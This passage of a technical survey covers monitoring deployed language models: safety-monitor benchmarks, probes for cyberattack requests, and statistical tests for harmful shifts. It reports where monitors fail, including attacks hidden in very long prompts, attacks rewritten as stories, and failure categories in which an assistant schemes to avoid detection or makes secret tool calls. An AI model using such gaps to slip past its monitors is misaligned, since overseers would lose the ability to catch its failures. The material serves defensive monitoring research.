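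The way a probe represents its input also affects how well it survives a shift. Bakker and Louizos describe each hidden state by its relation to a set of reference examples instead of by its raw coordinates. When they trained probes on the MATH dataset and tested them on the school arithmetic of GSM8K with the same model, this raised the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753. When they also changed the model, the new probe still scored 0.705. But on safety data, it did no better than an ordinary probe (0.779 against 0.783), so an operator can't assume it will help.

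### Unfamiliar safety failures in MOOD

Safety monitors are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers train them on nearly every known failure. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own monitors on data that left out certain failures. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets that contain only the omitted failures.

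Four of the test sets have unusual prompts, covering jailbreaks, lies about missing or failed tools, secret tool calls and insecure code. The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies, in which the assistant schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user to an extreme degree or tries to control what the user does.

The basic monitor was a guard model, made by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B to classify conversations. Feng and colleagues added two detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is. One uses perplexity under a language model trained on safe conversations. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance from the guard's hidden states on safe conversations, taken at the last token. They combined the scores by adding a weighted detector score to the guard's:

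$$S=S_{\text{guard}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. No unfamiliar failures influenced this choice, which makes the test more realistic. They set each alarm threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations exceeded it.

| Share of conversations flagged | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
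|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
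| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The paper reports average detection rates of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the rates drop to 31.3% and 39.2%, while the gain from the detectors rises slightly, from 6.9 to 7.9 percentage points.

An operator who tested the guard only on familiar kinds of conversation would expect it to catch nine out of ten unsafe ones, but it caught less than a third of the unsafe conversations of new kinds.

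Adding the detectors was roughly as effective as allowing more false alarms. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the guard alone reached an average of 44.1%, close to the combined monitor's 45.7% at 1%. At 0.5%, the combinations were ahead by only one to two points, and that threshold depends on about 11 safe conversations, so these small differences mean little. The paper also reports two different results for the full combination at 1%, 44.8% in one table and 45.7% in another.

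Feng and colleagues emphasise that a small guard with detectors can match a guard 20 times larger, but this held for Qwen2.5 and not for Gemma 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard, and adding both detectors to that larger guard raised its average by only 0.4 points.

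Perplexity helped to detect extreme flattery, where many words were unusual. But a lie about a failed tool may involve only a few unusual tokens, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them. The hidden states had a different limitation. When Feng and colleagues plotted those of their largest Qwen guard, flattery and controlling replies lay mostly along the same line from safe to unsafe as familiar conversations. Training can make internal signals less informative, because a network may stop representing differences its training task didn't require. Even so, distances in the fine-tuned guard's hidden states gave a higher average than those in the original Gemma model (44.8% against 39.4%).

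The Swahili conversations were translations of safe ones from the familiar data, but the Mahalanobis combination flagged 98.4% of them and only 1.8% of the insecure code. It measured how far a conversation lay from its training data, which in this case had little to do with harm. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced these false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average detection, but that rate is still well above the intended 1%. Someone also has to confirm that the new conversations are harmless before adding them, and repeat the check for each new language or product.

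Training on more kinds of failure helped with some failures more than others. For the smallest Gemma guard, adding the other six test sets to the training data raised detection of scheming to 70%, while separate guards, each trained with only one of the extra sets, together caught 36%. For secret tool calls, the figures were 23% and 8%. In most other cases, training on all the sets at once did no better than combining the separate guards.

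### Long prompts and attacks on Gemini

MOOD uses open models and constructed conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports how Google DeepMind's probes performed on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not wrong answers. They use activations the model has already computed, so they need far less compute than a second language model.

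Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with an attack request placed before, after or among the contents of several software repositories. They also tested them on known jailbreaks and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
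|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
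| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Long prompts almost completely defeated the probe that averaged over tokens. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. The probe still raised few false alarms, so an operator watching the alarm rate would see nothing wrong. Measuring prompt length would make this shift easy to detect.

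Using the highest score in the prompt avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. One probe that used the highest score missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

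An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues' preferred version uses these weights to average token scores within short windows, ten tokens wide by default, and then takes the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a few stray tokens, and taking the highest average keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting an attack. This version missed 3.0% of long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

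The change of design did not solve the other problems. The preferred probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The simple probe that used the highest moving average missed far fewer attacks in both categories, but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

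The probes came close to the larger language models at this task but did not beat them. Kramár and colleagues combine the errors into one score, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. The preferred probe scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another new probe scored 2.50%, which was better only than the smaller Flash Lite, although the text says it outperformed all the language models.

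Combining the two kinds of classifier seemed to work best. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the error was lower than for either classifier alone. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the improvement is not certain, but most of the cost saving remains. The arrangement depends on the probe giving unfamiliar attacks borderline scores. If an attack scores well inside the safe range, Flash never receives it.

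### A monitor for models it has not seen

Changing the model creates a further difficulty, because hidden states in different models have different sizes and coordinates. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) instead uses token probabilities and attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. Attention heads with similar roles can appear in different places in different models, so the monitor is designed to ignore the order of heads within a layer.

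LEMON was trained on five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and tested on a sixth, with each of the six serving as the test model in turn. Its better version averaged an AUROC of 0.694 at detecting unsupported statements in the models' replies, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities alone and 0.514 for hidden-state probes. Removing token probabilities from LEMON lowered its score to 0.656, so most of its advantage came from the attention maps. On ten further models and two new datasets, it scored 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities.

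The low score for hidden-state probes is weak evidence about what hidden states contain. Bar-Shalom and colleagues padded the vectors to equal length but did not align their coordinates, so there was little reason to expect a probe trained on one model to work on another. Bakker and Louizos show that probes can transfer between models when the representations are comparable. LEMON's score for judging individual statements is also modest, and a language model supplied the labels for some of the test models. LEMON's main practical advantage is that an operator can use it on a new model before anyone has labelled that model's replies.

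## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones with a few labels

LEMON can score a model's replies before anyone has labelled them, but only labels on that model's replies can confirm that the scores are right. When a change triggers an alarm, the operator also needs either labels or an assumption about the change to tell whether it has lowered accuracy.

### Two worlds with identical logs

Suppose a medical service's model answers 1,000 questions, 300 of which ask whether a newly approved drug is safe with alcohol. The model answers yes to all 300, and 630 of its other 700 answers are correct. Its overall accuracy is 93% if the drug is safe with alcohol, but 63% if the combination is dangerous.

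As with the changed tax rate, the questions, replies and hidden states are identical in both worlds. An estimate of 78% would be 15 points off in each, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them.

Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this for classifiers. They assume that the operator knows the exact distributions of the old data, $p_0(x,y)$, and the new inputs, $p_1(x)$. Even then, the operator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if an assumption about the shift leaves only one possible $p_1(y\mid x)$, the new relation between inputs and correct answers.

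The proof takes two relations between inputs and labels that fit the same data, where each label is 0 or 1. It then constructs a classifier that answers 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under the first relation than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely. This classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first relation on every input where the two differ, so its accuracy is lower under that relation, even though the data can't show which relation holds. More unlabelled data can't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount. A particular model might have the same accuracy under both relations, but the operator couldn't know that.

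The assumption can change the answer a lot. Suppose 200 of 1,000 old messages were complaints, and the word "refund" appeared in 160 of the complaints and 80 of the other messages. A model that flags every message containing "refund" as a complaint makes 120 errors, or 12%. Later, the share of messages containing "refund" rises from 24% to 45%.

Under covariate shift, a message with the word is as likely to be a complaint as before, and the new error rate is

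$$0.45\times\tfrac{80}{240}+0.55\times\tfrac{40}{760}\approx 17.9\%.$$

Under label shift, complaints have become more common but their wording hasn't changed. Complaints must then make up half of all messages for "refund" to appear in 45% of them, and the error rate is

$$0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.1=15\%.$$

Both calculations use the same messages. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves and conclude that no single method, including their own average thresholded confidence, can be right under both kinds of shift.

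The result means that no monitor can guarantee an accuracy estimate under every shift without labels, however many signals it combines. An operator can still detect that the inputs or outputs have changed, or estimate accuracy under a stated assumption such as covariate shift. But an estimate under covariate shift also requires the old data to include every kind of input in the new traffic, and it won't include questions about a new drug. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes the same limit for medical AI, where label-free tests can flag a possible loss of performance but can't measure its size. The remaining option is to label some of the new replies.

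### A tolerance for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that uses such labels. Like Dolin and colleagues' performance test, it ignores drops in quality up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A shift is harmful only if $R_1>R_0+\varepsilon$, where $R_0$ is the model's risk (its average loss, which can be the error rate) before release and $R_1$ is its risk now.

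A shift that looks small can do more harm than one that looks large. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Of three distortions, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points, even though it looks milder to a person than blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag over it.

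They also ran a test for any departure from the old data on two simulated streams in which the mix of two classes changed slowly. The change was harmless in one stream but substantially increased the error rate in the other. The test behaved about the same on both, even though its scores used the true labels.

Their own procedure needs a labelled sample from before release and a stream of labels afterwards. From the first, the operator computes an upper bound $U$ on the old risk. From the second, the operator computes a lower bound $L_t$ on the new risk and updates it as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when

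$$L_t>U+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the old error rate was 10% on 1,000 labelled answers, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The monitor then raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 17.5%. This avoids alarms over small increases in error, but a model whose error rate has risen to 16% could run indefinitely without triggering an alarm.

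### Daily checks

An operator who tests for harm every day also has to limit false alarms over the whole period. The chance of a false alarm grows with each repeated test, just as it does with each separate alarm. If nothing has changed, 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Repeated tests that reuse earlier data still accumulate false alarms, though more slowly than independent tests would. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this for a z-test that compared recent scores with a baseline at the 5% level and ran again after every new score. This procedure, which Li calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

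The operator could make each test stricter so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. One such correction, which Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, gives the $i$-th test a share of that total proportional to $1/i^2$, so the thirtieth test has a permitted false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000. Another halves the rate with each test, which leaves the thirtieth with about one in 21 billion. Both corrections are valid, but they make real drops hard to detect because they don't account for how much data successive tests share.

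A better solution is a bound that is valid at all times at once, so that

$$P(\text{for some } t,\; L_t>R_1)\le\delta.$$

The operator can check such a bound after every label and stop at any point without raising the chance of a false alarm above $\delta$.

Betting gives one way to construct it, as in Leong's monitor for safety scores. To test the claim that the error rate is at most 10%, start with a total of 1. Multiply it by 2.8 after each wrong answer and by 0.8 after each right one. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

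$$0.1\times 2.8+0.9\times 0.8=1,$$

so the total has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however long the monitor runs. If the true error rate is 30%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 20 labels. At 20%, it takes about 110.

Large drops in quality therefore require far fewer labels to detect than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar result for another test of this kind, whose expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger. The bet above works for a fixed limit on the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, also valid at all times, for the average error rate over a period in which the rate drifts.

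### Fifty labels and 1,000 predictions

Even with a good test, human labels may arrive too slowly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that predicts which answers are wrong. A small random sample of human labels corrects any bias in these predictions.

Suppose the predictor marks 10% of 1,000 answers as wrong. People then label another 50 answers and find seven errors, or 14%. The predictor marked four of these 50 as wrong, or 8%, so its error rate was 6 points too low. The corrected estimate for all the traffic is 10% + 6% = 16%.

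The labels alone would have given an estimate of 14%. The corrected estimate is higher because the predictor predicted a lower error rate for the 50 labelled answers than for the other 1,000, which suggests that the labelled ones happened to be easier.

In general, let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $\hat e_i$ be the prediction. With $n$ labelled answers and $N$ unlabelled ones, the estimate is

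$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat e_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(e_i-\eta\,\hat e_i\right).$$

The weight $\eta$ determines how much the estimate depends on the predictor. It is 1 in the example, and at 0 the estimate doesn't use the predictor. The two terms with $\hat e$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is bad, as long as the operator chooses $\eta$ without looking at the current data.

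Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 labels. If the four answers marked by the predictor were among the seven errors, the standard error of the correction is 3.4 percentage points. Sampling error in the 1,000 predictions raises the total only to 3.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23%. Predictions for 10,000 answers would reduce the total standard error only to 3.4 points, while 200 labels would reduce it to 1.9.

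The labels alone have a standard error of 4.9 points, so the predictor helps about as much here as doubling the number of labels. But if it had found only three of the seven errors and marked one good answer as wrong, the correction would still be 6 points and the standard error would be 4.5. A predictor that errs in both directions can have little average bias and still barely reduce the standard error.

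(These intervals are for a single check. Bounds that are valid at all times are wider.)

### Harder questions from step 200

Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, with questions from five benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 it also received harder questions, which a larger Qwen model had answered wrongly.

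The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labels. The monitor therefore needed about 30 fewer labels, or 6%. By the time of the alarm, its predictor had assessed 8,000 answers, about 4,800 of them after the harder questions arrived.

A better predictor made a larger difference. The table gives the average step at which the alarm went off for five predictors, with the weight $\eta$ either fixed at 1 or adjusted using the previous 60 steps.

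| Predictor | Alarm, fixed weight | Alarm, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the delay after step 280 was 170 steps, about a third shorter than the 250 steps for labels alone. Adjusting the weight helped every predictor, but it helped the best one least. In a separate test on images, an inaccurate predictor with a fixed weight could do worse than labels alone, while adjusting the weight brought the results about level with labels alone.

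The gains are modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible estimates. With one label per step and a weight of 1, the estimate at a single step can lie between −1 and 2, while a label alone is either 0 or 1. A bound that holds at all times must allow for these extremes. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay when the harm is present from the start. For a true error rate of 50% and a limit of 42%, with the best settings for each method, the formula gives about 152 steps for labels alone. A predictor that removed 60% of the variance would shorten this only to about 123.

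The definition of harm adds a further delay, because the monitor averages the risk over all steps since it started. If the error rate jumps by $\Delta$ after $T$ healthy steps, the average passes the tolerance at step

$$\frac{T\Delta}{\Delta-\varepsilon}.$$

If the monitor crosses its limit at step 280 after a single jump at step 200, the jump was 3.5 times the tolerance. If the same jump came after 2,000 healthy steps, the monitor would not cross its limit until step 2,800. It would take 800 steps instead of 80 to detect the harm, only because the model had worked well for longer.

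The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test raises one. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ steps. Zhang and colleagues normally set $\delta$ at 0.25, which would guarantee an average of only four steps. An operator who wanted at least 1,000 would need a $\delta$ of 0.001 for each test, and each test would then be slower to raise an alarm.

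Without restarts, a $\delta$ of 0.25 means that a healthy system has up to a 25% chance of ever causing a false alarm. On question-answering streams with no harmful change, the observed false-alarm rate stayed below a target of 15%. That is still high for an alarm that might lead to retraining. By the same approximate formula, lowering the part of $\delta$ assigned to the new data from 20% to 1% would make the delay about 2.9 times as long.

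The image experiments included a monitor that used no labels. It never raised an alarm, although the error rate passed the limit at step 600 and the method with a predictor detected this at about step 760. The label-free monitor also depends on an assumption about the errors of its substitute for the true loss, as expected from the impossibility result.

In another image test, the monitor used the classifier's own confidence as the predictor and raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone. Confidence scores can therefore speed up this kind of monitor, and the labels correct the estimate if the scores become overconfident.

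### Late and selected labels

The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call "assumption-free" still requires labels that represent the traffic at each step. Labels from last month can't correct this month's predictions if the predictor's bias has changed since then.

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, in batches, which delays any alarm by at least as long as the labels take to arrive. Late labels can also bias the estimate if some outcomes become known sooner than others. For example, a hospital that predicts whether patients will return within 30 days may learn on day three that one patient has returned, but it can't confirm that another has stayed away until day 30. If it used each label immediately, the early sample would contain only patients who returned. The hospital can avoid this bias by waiting until the 30 days are over before using any labels from patients discharged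 on the same day.

Zhang and colleagues tested an extension for steps that have no labels, but only on images. It uses the label-free bound for those steps, so it again depends on the assumption behind that bound.

Operators also tend to label the answers that look suspicious, which makes the average of the labels misleading. Suppose a service marks 100 of 1,000 answers as suspicious, then checks half of the suspicious answers and a tenth of the other 900. It finds 20 errors among the 50 suspicious answers it checked and 9 among the 90 others. The raw error rate among the checked answers is 29 out of 140, or 21%.

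To correct this, the operator divides each error by its chance of selection:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{20}{0.5}+\frac{9}{0.1}\right)=13\%.$$

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with predictions from language models. The method checks more of the answers whose human labels are hard to predict, and its bounds are valid at all times. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. However, it assumes that the data distribution stays fixed, so it doesn't detect changes in the rate it measures.

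The value of targeting difficult answers is also uncertain. Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for averages corrected by predictions, choosing what to label based on uncertainty is eventually no better than labelling at a fixed rate.

The correction works only if the operator knows each answer's chance of selection and no chance is zero. User complaints don't meet this condition, because nobody knows how likely a user is to report a given error, and users may almost never report a convincing wrong answer. Complaints can prompt an investigation, as they did at Anthropic, but estimating the error rate requires a separate random sample. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single error with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors and can dominate the estimate.

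### Model judges that change

Many operators save money by having a strong language model supply the labels. If its verdicts replace human labels, operators can't tell whether the model became stricter or the product got worse. If the model is only the predictor in Zhang and colleagues' method, and people still provide the labels, a change in the model affects how quickly the monitor detects a shift, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

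Li separates changes in the judge from changes in the product with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of these anchor answers at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a persistent change in the gap must come from the judge.

Li tested this on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers each, replacing one Gemini judge with another after the first 300. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the test identified a change of judge in all 60 streams of assistant replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it identified the change in only four of 60 streams on each dataset. Two of the 60 successes on assistant replies may have been luck, because another table gives a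 detection rate of 97% and two of 60 unchanged streams set off the alarm.

The new judge was slightly more lenient, so it could not have made the product look worse. Li therefore also tested the original judge with a stricter scoring prompt. The product monitor then raised false alarms about quality, sometimes long before the anchors showed that the judge's scoring had changed. Li's rule attributes a product alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before it or within a set number of answers after it. On assistant replies, the rule gave the wrong verdict in 29 of 120 streams with a wait of 50 answers, and in 10 with a wait of 300.

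In half of those 120 streams, the product had also become worse. The rule still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge makes the product scores unreliable. An operator who fixed the judge and stopped there would miss the real drop, so the product needs a fresh check afterwards.

The anchors also can't show that an unchanged judge is unsuited to new material. If an update makes the product write longer and more confident replies, which the judge has always overrated, the judge's scores will rise while its verdicts on the old anchors stay the same. People have to label some of the new replies to detect this.
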